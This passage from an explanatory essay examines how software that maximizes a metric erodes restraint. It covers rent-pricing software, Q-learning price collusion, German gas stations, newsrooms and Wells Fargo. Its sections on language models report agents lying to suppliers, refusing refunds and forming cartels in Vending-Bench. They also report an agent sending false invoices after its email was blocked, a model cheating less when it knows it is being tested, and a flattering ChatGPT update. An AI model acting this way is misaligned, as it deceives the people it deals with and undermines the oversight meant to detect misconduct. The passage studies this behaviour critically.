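| RealPage phoned landlords for private information | No such surveys |
| Landlords discussed pricing at RealPage's meetings | RealPage may not discuss pricing strategies there |

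RealPage also may not require landlords to accept its recommendations, and a court-appointed monitor is to check that it complies. The settlement leaves the software in place but changes its data and defaults. If Calder-Wang and Kim are right about LRO, removing the private data may not end the coordination.

New York and California have gone further. In 2025, New York passed a law that bars landlords from setting rents with software that coordinates between them, and RealPage sued to block it on free-speech grounds. A California law in force since January 2026 covers every industry. It restricts the use of shared pricing algorithms to limit competition and forbids coercing anyone to adopt the price such an algorithm recommends. The ban on coercion is aimed at practices like RealPage's, which escalated disagreements to a manager's boss.

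### Programs that learn not to undercut each other

RealPage's users shared a supplier, and many of them talked to each other. Economists have also asked whether separate pricing programs could arrive at high prices with no communication at all. Many of their experiments use Q-learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error. It keeps a table with a value for each price it could charge in each situation, which is its estimate of the total profit that would follow. After each round it updates one entry:

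new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit now + δ × best value in the next situation)

The learning rate α sets how much one result changes the estimate, and δ sets how much future profit counts compared with profit now. The program usually picks the price with the highest estimated value but sometimes tries another at random.

Suppose two shops both charged a high price last week. One shop's pricing program, which has not been told that the shop has a rival, assigns a value of 100 to both a high price and a low price. Its learning rate is α = 0.1 and its discount factor is δ = 0.9. If the shop charges the high price again, it earns 10 and returns to the same situation, so the value of the high price stays at 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (10 + 90) = 100. If the shop cuts its price, it earns 14, but its rival will respond with a cut, and the best value in that situation is only 80. The value of the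 low price falls to 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (14 + 72) = 98.6, so the program now ranks the high price above it.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let two such programs compete in a simulated market. Each could choose from 15 prices and remembered only the prices from the previous round. Their profits were typically 70–90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

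High prices could mean that the programs were colluding or that they had simply failed to learn to compete. To find out which, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its price in response, and over the next several rounds both gradually returned to the high price. This punishment made the original cut unprofitable in nearly all cases. With three or four competitors, the programs earned less, but still well above the competitive level.

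The most obvious objection is the training time. In a typical experiment, the programs' pricing took about 850,000 rounds to stabilize. A shop that changed its prices daily would need more than 2,300 years, and one that changed them every minute would need about 19 months. A company could train its program in a simulation first, but a real rival might behave differently from the simulated one. This objection applies much less to language-model agents, which have reached high prices in similar simulations without such long training.

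The simulated market was also unusually simple, with identical firms and steady demand. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022) found that whether pricing programs reach high prices depends heavily on their design. Programs that learned only from the price they had just charged tended to reach high prices, while those that also calculated what other prices would have earned set much more competitive prices.

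### German gas stations

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) looked for the same effect outside the laboratory. Pricing software became widely available to German gas stations in 2017. No public record showed which stations had adopted it, so the researchers inferred adoption from sudden changes in how often a station changed its prices, how fast it responded to rivals, and other pricing behavior.

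Stations with no nearby competitor did not increase their margins after adopting the software. In markets with two stations, margins also stayed the same if only one adopted it. If both did, margins rose, by 28% in a 2020 version of the study. The increase began about a year after both had adopted, which is consistent with the programs slowly learning not to undercut each other.

If the software had only been better at judging what drivers would pay, a station with no nearby rivals should have benefited too. The study is therefore better evidence that competition weakened than a general rise in prices would be. But Assad and colleagues had to infer who had adopted the software, and they did not see how it worked. The programs also need not have learned anything as complicated as those of Calvano and colleagues did. Research cited by Calder-Wang and Kim found that programs can raise prices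 without learning, by following a fixed rule based on a rival's price. A station gains little from a price cut if its rival will match it within minutes.

### Why one cheap landlord mattered

Competition had been an important restraint on prices in all these markets. A landlord who asked too much could lose tenants to the building across the street, whether or not the leasing agent was kind. The German results suggest that software can raise the metric mainly by weakening this pressure, and Calder-Wang and Kim's results suggest that it did so to some extent in rental housing.

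Competition still helped spread the software. According to the Department of Justice, one landlord said it gave him "chills" to imagine the disadvantage of not having YieldStar when others did. Landlords adopted the software as they competed to earn more from their buildings, but it made them compete less for tenants. Several other landlords told RealPage or each other that they preferred competitors who used it.

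One firm's restraint therefore mattered more here than in high-frequency trading, where a single trader who gave up sniping would not have changed the cost to investors. A manager who kept rents low in one building helped its tenants and gave tenants nearby a cheaper option. Roper described the same effect from the landlords' side, telling ProPublica, "If you have idiots undervaluing, it costs the whole system."

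## Language models given a sales, vote or approval target

The software in the earlier cases chose a rank, a bid, an order or a price. A large language model, which learns to produce text from a huge amount of human writing, chooses words and plans. It can write a sales pitch, bargain with a supplier or suggest to a rival that they both charge more, without anyone listing these actions in advance. Unlike a bidding formula, which contains only a metric and some limits, a language model may refuse to tell a profitable lie, because developers also train such models to be honest and considerate.

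A developer can train a language model to make high-scoring text more likely, as Meta did with ad text, using clicks as the metric. A developer can also instruct an already trained model to maximize a metric without specifying how.

### Training on an audience's choices

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) used a simulation to test the accuracy of model-written text, which Meta's trial of click-trained ads did not check. El and Zou gave two small open models, Qwen and Llama, three writing tasks: a sales pitch for an electronics product on Amazon, a campaign speech based on a real candidate's biography, and a social media post about a news article. In every prompt, they told the model to stay faithful to its source.

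For each of 1,024 products, the model wrote two pitches. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, played 20 customers, who each chose a pitch and gave reasons. El and Zou trained the first model to imitate the pitch that most customers preferred. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the customers' reasons. They repeated the procedure for speeches and posts, using simulated voters and readers. The trained and untrained models then competed on new material, and a stronger model, GPT-4o, checked their output for misleading claims or figures not in the source. The table gives results for the second version.

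| Model and task | How often the audience preferred the trained model | Type of content flagged | Flagged before training | Flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | Misleading claims | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | Misleading claims | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | Added figures | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | Added figures | 5.1% | 6.4% |
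| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | Added figures | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | Added figures | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Populist phrases such as "take back" also became more common in the speeches, rising from 27% to 30% for Qwen and from 23% to 25% for Llama.

El and Zou conclude that modest gains came with disproportionate increases in deception, but their headline figures make the tradeoff look worse than it was. They pair a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The 14.0% is a rise from 2.28% to 2.60% of Llama's pitches, or about three more per thousand. GPT-4o's count of deceptive pitches from the untrained model varied by more than that between checks. The 6.3-point sales gain also came from a different training run, in which misleading pitches increased by 5.7%.

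The increase in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts is far too large to be noise in the checking. But GPT-4o counted any figure missing from the source as disinformation. This rule correctly catches a post that raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80, but it would also catch a true figure that Qwen had learned elsewhere. Qwen's sales pitches also became more misleading, which is puzzling because customers hardly preferred them. El and Zou did not train a comparison model on randomly chosen pitches, so some of the change may come from the extra training itself and not from competition for customers.

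Simulated audiences have obvious limits. The ones in this study were short character sketches, some from films, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. When El and Zou replaced them with profiles listing age, sex, education, income and whether the person lived in a city, misleading pitches still increased by 18% on average and populist phrases by 19%. Added figures in speeches did not increase on average, and encouragement of dangerous behavior fell slightly.

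The simulation predicted human first impressions well. El and Zou showed pairs of Llama's pitches to 38 people, who preferred the trained model's version in 56.2% of 925 choices. But none of them received the product. One trained model made up the detail that a watch case was soft silicone. A real buyer could return the case and leave a bad review, which would give the seller a reason to stop making such claims.

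Apart from whatever honesty the models had already learned, the only restraint on them was the instruction to be faithful. Training worked against that instruction because it rewarded only the audience's choice, and customers chose without seeing the original product description. The only outside limit came from OpenAI's service, which refused to train GPT-4o-mini on election material but accepted the sales and social media jobs.

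### A vending machine and a bank balance

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, states the metric in the model's instructions. Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025) originally tested whether an agent could keep a simple business going for a long time, and the agents' performance often deteriorated. In the current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine in San Francisco for a simulated year. It looks for suppliers, bargains with them by email, sets prices and handles customers' complaints and refund requests. Some suppliers try to cheat it. The prompt tells the model that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance". In a competitive version, the Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email one another, but each has its own score.

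Tests of AI sellers score mainly the money made, so bad conduct commonly lowers a model's ranking only if it loses money, according to *AutoVend* (2026). Andon Labs reads the models' emails and written reasoning and reports their conduct separately. It counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose.

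The latest full comparison is Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026). The balances below are averages for models playing alone, and the last column describes the Arena.

| Model | Final balance | Suppliers and customers | Price agreements with rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for | None |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented rival bids, ignored refund requests | Proposed or joined them in all six games |
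| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds | None |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds | Considered and rejected them about 30 times |

The models often constructed their lies carefully. Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the lower amounts. An earlier model, Opus 4.6, listed not paying refunds among its successes for the year and estimated the savings at hundreds of dollars, according to Claude World, a website that summarized Andon Labs' report. Opus 4.6 also won a 40% discount by falsely telling a supplier that it bought from nobody else.

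Some language models readily fixed prices. A language model can propose a cartel in its first email because its training text describes many of them, whereas the Q-learning programs in the pricing experiments needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle on high prices. Futurism reported that Opus 4.6 organized a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3.

Сизов (2026), in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, describes a game in July 2026 between Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3. All three paid $1.50 a bottle for drinks. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, the others agreed, and Sol then charged $2.14. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus accused Sol of manipulation but declined to report the scheme, calling Sol's move competitive rather than fraudulent. When Opus matched the price, Sol asked the management to fine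 or disqualify it. The management's email address sent the same noncommittal reply to every report, and the management never intervened.

Opus 5 also broke agreements with rival agents, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Breaking such agreements doesn't always hurt the public, though. Customers paid a cent less because Sol cheated on the cartel, but they would have been better off still if nobody had proposed the cartel.

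### Restraint that comes and goes between versions

Anthropic released several Claude models during 2026, and their conduct in these tests did not improve steadily. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, released in May, joined fewer cartels than its predecessors and showed none of their deception. Deception returned in June with Fable 5, which planned to make a competitor depend on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that, in other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. Opus 5 then colluded in every Arena game, while Opus 5.5 did not collude in any.

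Each comparison uses only a few games against changing opponents, so some of these differences may be chance. But Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and refused every time, which is hard to attribute to chance. Since the metric rewarded collusion and nobody was going to punish it, the restraint must have come from the model's training. In that respect, Opus 5.5 is more like an employee who won't fix prices than like a bidding program. Its scruples were inconsistent, though, because it also lied to suppliers.

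These models may have earned less because of their restraint. Opus 4.8 earned less than the models before it, and Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5. But Opus 4.8 also did worse on one of Andon Labs' robotics tests, where lying to suppliers could not have helped, so it may have been less capable in some ways. Dishonesty was evidently not necessary for a high score, since GPT-6 Astra, which Andon Labs says never lied, had the highest balance in the September comparison, $15,515.

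A simulation can also make a model's behavior look worse or better than it would be in real use. A model that suspects its suppliers are imaginary may lie to them freely, or it may behave better because it suspects somebody is watching. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, recognized Vending-Bench and recalled details of how the simulation sets demand. It assumed that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that customers' complaints were test questions. It placed small orders that missed wholesale discounts, bargained weakly and finished twelfth.

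peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tested the effect of being watched more directly, on a task that offered an obvious way to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts. When the prompt began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior, it cheated in 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If it holds up, good conduct in a recognizable test is weak evidence of good conduct elsewhere.

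### Agents with real money

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) moved from simulation to the real world, giving seven models $300 each, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. Qwen 3.8 sent so much email that its providers blocked it. The block stopped the emails, but Qwen then began sending strangers invoices, totaling $12,431, for work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices at once. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from an internet forum and spammed them. Almost every agent was idle for most of the 72-hour test, and together they earned nothing.

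Andon Labs set rules in a similar test published in December. Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. They could not contact strangers to make sales, and they had to offer easy refunds. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 businesses lost money within 77 hours. Astra ranked first with no sales and an average loss of $89, partly because it spent so little. The models differed from those in the earlier test, so comparing the two can't show how much the rules helped.

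In 2025 Anthropic let a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, nicknamed Claudius, run a small shop in its San Francisco lunchroom with help from Andon Labs. The prompt, quoted in Willison's *Project Vend*, told Claudius that its task was "to generate profits". The shop failed because Claudius was too generous. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that employees talked it into selling them goods, notably tungsten cubes, at a heavy loss, and that at one point it claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. In its review of the first phase, Anthropic wrote that it would not hire Claudius.

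Claudius showed poor judgment when it held back from raising its metric. Developers train assistants to please the person they are talking to, and that person wanted a discount. Unlike Claudius, the leasing agents whom RealPage's designers thought too kind could tell a tenant in difficulty from a colleague playing a prank.

In a second phase, Anthropic used newer models, gave them better tools and put another AI agent above Claudius as its chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80% after that agent arrived, according to CalcSnippets' *Project Vend’s Phase Two Is What Happens When You Let an AI*. Software thus made the shop less generous, as RealPage's software had done with landlords, although the shop's earlier discounts had come from an AI rather than from people. The Decoder reports that the business became profitable, though customers could still manipulate the agents.

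Claudius gave stock away and its successors cheated their suppliers, but this difference may come from their settings rather than from newer models being more ruthless. Claudius dealt with real people who could keep pressing it, while the later models, in simulation, mostly dealt with suppliers who were themselves trying to overcharge. A model trained to please people may give in to a customer in conversation and still treat a supplier harshly by email. Nobody has published a comparison of the same model in both settings with the same prompt.

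### The update that made ChatGPT flatter people

OpenAI trained an update to GPT-4o on the approval of real users and released it on April 24 and 25, 2025. GPT-4o was then the model behind OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. When one user posed as someone with an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, ChatGPT praised "the clean burn of hunger", according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*.

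OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account of the causes. Sycophancy is the usual term for a model's tendency to flatter and agree. During training, several weighted reward signals rate the model's replies on matters such as accuracy, safety and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

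An invented example shows how this could have led the model to flatter. Someone asks for an opinion of a weak business plan. The main reward signal gives a frank reply 8 points and a flattering one 6, while the signal based on users' ratings gives the frank reply 5 and the flattering one 9. The frank reply wins if only the main signal counts, but the flattering one wins by 7.2 to 6.8 if users' ratings get 40% of the weight. OpenAI's account gives no real weights, but it describes the same mechanism. OpenAI believes that the changes in its GPT-4o update together weakened the influence of the main signal, which had been holding flattery in check. If so, the update accidentally removed some of the restraint the model had learned in training.

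A thumbs-up is an immediate proxy for a useful reply. It records how a person feels on reading the answer, so it misses later results, such as a business plan failing months afterwards. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

People reviewed the update before launch. OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behavior looked good, but none measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version, as one would expect with a flattering model. Some of the company's expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but they were concerned about tone and style and did not identify flattery as the problem. OpenAI had to weigh the good results against a few people's unease. It launched the update and later called this the wrong decision.

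By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it reduced the flattery by changing the instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Facebook took about three years to stop rewarding angry reactions. Flattery is easier to notice because every user can read it in the replies, while nobody outside Facebook could see how much weight it gave an emoji. OpenAI also had an earlier model ready to restore. It deserves credit for acting quickly, but this is its own account of its mistake, and it calls its diagnosis an early assessment.

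OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to treat behavior problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is a tester's impression and the user trials look good. Under that rule, the testers' unease in April could have delayed the update if someone had taken a vague complaint about tone seriously enough to investigate it.

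## Do people restrain a metric when they stay in the loop?

OpenAI launched the flattering update to ChatGPT even though some of its testers felt uneasy about it, so having people in a process does not ensure that they will restrain it. Better evidence on what people contribute comes from workplaces where software took over a decision while the metric stayed the same, or where some staff used their discretion more than others.

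### One slot on a news site's front page

Claussen, Peukert and Sen (2021), in *The Editor and the Algorithm*, compared editors with software at a large German news site from December 2017 to May 2018. The site had over 20 million visitors a month and earned most of its money from advertising, so it needed clicks. Each time someone opened the front page, they saw one of two versions at random. In one, an editor had arranged all the stories in the same order for every reader. In the other, software chose the fourth story from the roughly 80 that editors had already put on the page. It predicted which topic the reader was most likely to click on, using their past clicks and what other people were reading.

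| Comparison | Clicks on the software's choice, relative to the editors' |
|---|---|
| All visits, simple average | 1.1% fewer |
| The same reader's visits under each version | About 4% more |
| Readers with up to three earlier visits | Fewer |
| Readers with 50 earlier visits | 18.5% more |
| Six days when the software got no new personal data | 11% fewer |

The simple average is negative partly because it includes many people who visited only once, about whom the software had no data. The six days without new data happened by accident, because someone had written the year 2017 into the code and the software stopped receiving readers' latest clicks on January 1, 2018. Editors also did better on days with surprising news, such as sudden turns in Germany's coalition talks or gold medals at the Winter Olympics.

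Claussen and colleagues measured variety by squaring each topic's percentage share of a reader's clicks and adding up the results. Someone who read about only one topic would score 10,000, and someone who divided their clicks evenly between politics and sport would score 5,000. The average was about 7,500, and the software raised it by 6% for clicks on the fourth slot. The narrowing grew as people visited more often, and was greater for those who had read narrowly to begin with. But *Beyond Optimizing for Clicks* (Lu, Dumitrache and Graus, 2020) found that a recommender at the Dutch publisher FD Mediagroep led to more varied reading than editors' rankings did. Its studies were much smaller, with just over 1,200 users, but they suggest that personalization doesn't have to narrow what people read.

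The experiment provides little evidence that the German editors gave up clicks on principle. They watched the site's traffic figures closely, and the topics they put on the front page were largely the ones that drew the most clicks. Without personal data, the software had to rely on what was generally popular, and it got fewer clicks than the editors did. Its advantage came from giving each reader a different story, which an editor arranging one page for everybody could not do. However, the experiment left the top three stories to the editors, and they would probably be most inclined to put importance ahead of clicks there.

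Claussen and colleagues estimate that automating the whole page would bring in about $18,000 a month in extra advertising revenue, before the cost of staff to run the system. Leaving the page to editors therefore cost little for a site of this size. In the published version, Peukert, Sen and Claussen (2024) calculate that the best combination of editors and software could increase clicks by up to 13%. A company may therefore keep people in the loop because they help raise the metric.

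### Newsrooms with live traffic figures

Many newsrooms show journalists how many people are reading each story at that moment and let them decide how to respond. In *The Traffic Factories*, Petre (2015) studied two organizations that used the same tool, Chartbeat, very differently.

Gawker Media, a network of blogs, displayed its most-read stories on a large screen and ranked its writers by the visitors they attracted. It paid bonuses to sites that beat their growth targets. It also expected each writer to bring in at least 1,000 visitors for every $20 of salary, so a writer earning $5,000 a month would have needed about 250,000 visitors. Those who fell short for long risked losing their jobs. Writers responded by repeating subjects that had drawn visitors before and posting as often as they could, which left less time for reporting. When managers required writers to join the discussion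 under 80% of their posts, some met the target with comments like "great point!"

Even at Gawker, people limited their pursuit of traffic in some ways. Editors published long articles that they knew would draw few readers, then looked for something popular to make up the difference. One editor, A.J. Daulerio, assigned a different writer each day to chase traffic so that the others could work on more serious stories. According to Nieman Lab, he banned photo galleries and pornographic or racist posts even for the writer on traffic duty.

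The New York Times did not show most reporters the traffic figures or use the figures in their annual reviews. Its editors feared that reporters would drift toward celebrity stories, or misread the numbers and use them to dispute editors' decisions. The paper's prestige and family ownership gave it some protection from commercial pressure, so a poorer publication might not have been able to show the same restraint.

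Petre also describes an editor overruling software. When the cardinals elected a new pope in 2013, a program advised the British tabloid The Sun to put a story about the singer Katy Perry above that news. The paper's digital editor, Derek Brown, refused because the pope was more important, and said the program gave similar advice every day. Chartbeat's staff often told each other this story. They left placement advice out of their own product because they expected journalists to resent it, so editors' scruples influenced software that other newsrooms used.

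Christin (2014), in *When it comes to chasing clicks, journalists say one thing*, reports on more than 400 hours of observation in six American and French newsrooms. Many writers told her they did not care about traffic, yet they nearly always checked whether they were among the ten most read. Some wrote one piece of clickbait for every five articles to raise their numbers so that they could write the others as they liked. Christin also found that editors at a New York site used the figures to make important decisions, while their writers were fairly unconcerned. At a Paris site, the editors had mixed feelings about the figures and the writers were fixated on them.

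Journalists at two publications openly resisted numerical targets, and most of them ended up leaving. *Making Peace with Metrics* (Christin and Petre, 2020) describes a Paris web magazine whose managers announced in 2012 that they would send each journalist a monthly report on their output and the site's traffic. The staff refused numerical goals and asked for editorial ones. Most of them eventually left, and the newsroom shrank from fifteen full-time journalists in 2014 to four in 2018. In 2019, the new owners of Deadspin, a sports site that had belonged to Gawker, demanded four times as many page views and told the staff to write only about sports. The executive editor resigned, the owners fired her replacement for resisting, and the remaining editorial staff quit within days. Traffic then collapsed. Deadspin's journalists had used traffic figures for years without objecting, and they left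 because the new owners seemed to care about nothing else.

### Wells Fargo's sales goals

Employees at Wells Fargo, one of the largest US banks, committed fraud to raise a metric, even though no software chose their actions. The metric was the number of products, such as checking accounts and credit cards, that each household held. Managers treated it as a proxy for a close customer relationship. They aimed for eight products per household, although the average was about six, and gave branch staff daily sales goals that many could not meet honestly.

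Some employees opened accounts that customers had not asked for and moved the customers' money into them to make the accounts look genuine. In September 2016 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, said employees might have opened about 1.5 million deposit accounts and applied for 565,000 credit cards without permission. A later review raised the possible total to about 3.5 million accounts. The bank paid $185 million in penalties in 2016 and another $3 billion in 2020 to settle federal investigations.

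This is the causal form of Goodhart's law, since an account that a customer doesn't know about adds to the count without creating any relationship with the customer. It was also bad business, because the bank's first round of refunds for fees on these accounts came to less than $3 million, a tiny fraction of what the scandal cost it.

Many people objected to the practice, but senior managers mostly blamed dishonest individuals and kept the goals. Internal investigators had warned about it by 2004, employees called the bank's ethics line, and the Los Angeles Times described the pressure on staff in 2013. The bank fired about 5,300 people over five years for improper sales, but several employees said it fired them for complaining. In 2017 the Labor Department ordered the bank to reinstate a manager who had lost his job after reporting suspected fraud by his subordinates, and to pay him about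 $5.4 million. The bank disputed the order.

Those 5,300 were roughly 1% of the branch staff each year. The rest may have met their goals honestly, missed them or escaped detection, so nobody knows how many refused to cheat. Employees who refused could not protect customers whose accounts were handled by colleagues. The level of the goals seems to have mattered more than these refusals. An inquiry by the bank's independent directors found that reports of misconduct rose as the goals became harder to reach and fell after 2013, when managers began to ease them.

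### Managers who overruled a hiring test

Wells Fargo's staff had little freedom to ignore their target. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied managers with more freedom at 15 companies hiring for simple service jobs similar to data entry or call-center work. The companies introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, from most to least promising. They encouraged managers to use the ratings but let them hire whomever they preferred.

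The main measure of success was how long new employees stayed, because turnover was high and training was expensive. People hired after the test was introduced stayed about 25% longer. For each person hired, Hoffman and colleagues counted one exception for every applicant with a better rating whom the manager passed over. Suppose three green and two yellow applicants want two jobs, and the manager hires one of each color. The manager has passed over two greens to hire a yellow, which makes two exceptions. The maximum is six, if the manager hires both yellows, so the exception rate is 2 ÷ 6, or 33%. The average rate was 22%.

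Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. An exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with about 6% shorter employment, even among managers at the same location with similar applicants. Companies later hired some of the green and yellow applicants whom managers had passed over for a red one, and these later hires stayed 12–14% longer than the red applicant did. Hoffman and colleagues found no sign that workers hired as exceptions made up for their shorter stays by being more productive.

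The data do not include job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have been cases where the better-rated applicant declined. The managers also did not supervise the people they hired, and managers' judgment might be more useful in complicated jobs or when they work with the new employee. Even so, the results are good evidence that managers often overruled the test because of bias or error.

These data are weaker evidence about restraint, which by definition lowers the metric. A manager who hired a yellow applicant because the applicant badly needed the work would look the same in the data as one who did so because they both liked the same sports. Hoffman and colleagues' model treats both as a departure from the company's interests. To separate kindness from favoritism, a study would have to record managers' reasons and what happened to the applicants they turned away.

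### Can overseers correct an algorithm?

Governments often require an official to review an algorithm's recommendation before acting on it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green compared 41 such policies with research on how people use algorithms. He concluded that people generally cannot provide the oversight these policies require, because they are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong and may follow bad advice and reject good advice. Requiring review can then make a faulty system look safe and shift blame to the reviewer when it fails. Green wants agencies to show that a proposed form of oversight works before they rely on it.

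Other officials hardly use the algorithm. Christin's *Algorithms in practice* compares newsrooms with criminal courts, where software estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend or miss a hearing. In both, she found people dragging their feet, gaming the system or criticizing it openly. According to Stanford News' *Stanford scholar analyzes responses to algorithms in journalism, criminal justice* (2017), many judges and prosecutors ignored the risk scores, partly because they distrusted the private companies behind some of them. Brayne and Christin found similar resistance among police, and argue that predictive software moves discretion to less visible parts of an organization, where people are harder to hold accountable.

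Green's conclusion is mainly about detecting errors. An official may be unable to tell whether a risk score is accurate, but a leasing agent can see that a tenant can't afford a recommended rent without finding a mistake in the recommendation. Poor results at detecting errors do not show that people would also fail to notice this kind of harm, but they do show that having a person present is not enough, especially if disagreeing takes extra work.

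### Refusal, inconsistency and limited effort

People may restrain a metric because they refuse to do something they think is wrong, because they are inconsistent, or because they put limited effort into raising it.

People do sometimes refuse on moral grounds to maximize a metric. The Sun's editor put the pope first, and RealPage's designers complained that leasing agents' empathy was keeping rents down. But such refusal is unreliable protection where pay and jobs depend on the metric, as the dismissals at Wells Fargo suggest. Executives at Meta had far more power to refuse than a bank clerk and still often favored the metric. Scruples can also serve the wrong people, as when Nasdaq dealers thought it unprofessional to quote a better price.

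A designer can turn a refusal into a rule if it is known in advance. Daulerio's ban on racist posts would work as a filter if the software could recognize them. Lu and colleagues built an editorial value into their recommender by re-ranking its suggestions to favor what they call dynamic articles, without reducing its accuracy. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (2025) describes a similar aim at the Norwegian newspaper Aftenposten, where journalistic values limit how far the company wants to personalize the main feed. Such rules apply every time, even when a manager is pressing for more clicks. But they cover only the cases someone anticipated, while a person can object to one that nobody foresaw.

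Inconsistency has much less value. Hiring managers varied widely in how often they followed the test, and their exceptions lowered the metric with no sign that anyone benefited. Variation does keep one manager's mistake from becoming every manager's mistake. A designer could imitate this by having software choose at random among several good options, or by using different models in different places. Random choice would weaken the pursuit of the metric, but it would be as likely to skip a harmless action as a harmful one.

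Limited effort is the explanation for restraint with the broadest support in these cases, and it doesn't require good intentions. The German editors could not arrange a separate page for each reader, and people read a little more widely as a result. Journalists who avoided the traffic figures could not tailor every story to them. This restraint weakened when employers tied pay or dismissal to the metric, as they did with Gawker's writers and Wells Fargo's branch staff.

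It is also the easiest of the three to write into software. A designer can cap the number of actions, withhold some personal data or tell the system to stop once it reaches a target. The owner has to set the limit below what the software could achieve and accept the lost revenue. The target also has to be achievable honestly, because a target of eight products per household still rewards cheating until the system reaches it.

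## Competition or automation: which made the pursuit harder?

An organization whose staff put limited effort into improving a metric can lose that restraint if it replaces them with software or if a rival forces it to demand more of them.

If organizations pursued their metrics harder mainly because of competition, software was only a better tool for competing as they already did. But if the main cause was automation, then people had been holding back, even where their managers wanted the maximum, and automation removed that restraint.

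Competition and automation may also strengthen each other, as when competition pushes a firm to buy software that lacks its staff's scruples. Suppose, using invented numbers, that salespeople mislead 2 customers in 100 without rivals and 4 with them, while software misleads 5 without rivals and 12 with them. Rivals alone add 2 and software alone adds 3, so the last figure would be 7 if the effects simply added up, and the other 5 come from the combination.

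### Placing the cases

In the table below, competition counts as strong if customers, readers or traders could easily go elsewhere. Four cases are new: benefit agencies in Australia and Michigan, public broadcasters in Europe, and a laboratory market in which people traded the lives of mice.

| | Weak competition | Strong competition |
|---|---|---|
| **People decide** | Nasdaq dealers before 1994; benefit officers in Australia and Michigan before automation; the New York Times, in part | Gawker's writers; editors at the German news site; Wells Fargo's branches; leasing agents before RealPage; the mouse market |
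| **Software decides** | Benefit agencies in Australia and Michigan after automation; public broadcasters, in part; gas stations with no nearby rival; Anthropic's lunchroom shop; language models playing Vending-Bench alone | High-frequency trading; ad auctions; feeds at Facebook, Instagram, X and the Chinese video platform; Netflix; ChatGPT; gas stations with a nearby rival; RealPage's clients; models competing for sales or votes |

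Some of these placements are debatable. RealPage's clients had plenty of rivals, but many of them used the same software. The hiring test and the courts' risk scores fit neither row, because the software only advised the people who decided. The table omits the trading crashes because they came from faults and badly chosen rules, not from anyone pursuing a metric harder.

The most informative comparisons stay within one business. German gas stations nearly fill the bottom row, because stations with and without a nearby rival adopted pricing software, and their earlier margins provide a baseline. RealPage's clients switched from leasing agents to software while renting out the same buildings. The same language models played Vending-Bench alone and against rivals.

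Comparisons between industries are much weaker. Wells Fargo and Facebook differ in who makes each decision, but also in their products, the laws that apply to them, how they pay staff and how many people they affect. If one of them pursued its metric harder, any of these differences could be the reason.

### Robodebt: a savings target and no rivals

Australia's Department of Human Services, which paid benefits to people who were out of work, studying or ill, had no competitors. Between 2015 and 2019 it ran a scheme, soon known as Robodebt, that demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people, many of whom owed nothing. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), investigated the scheme. The account below mainly follows the overview of the inquiry's findings reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

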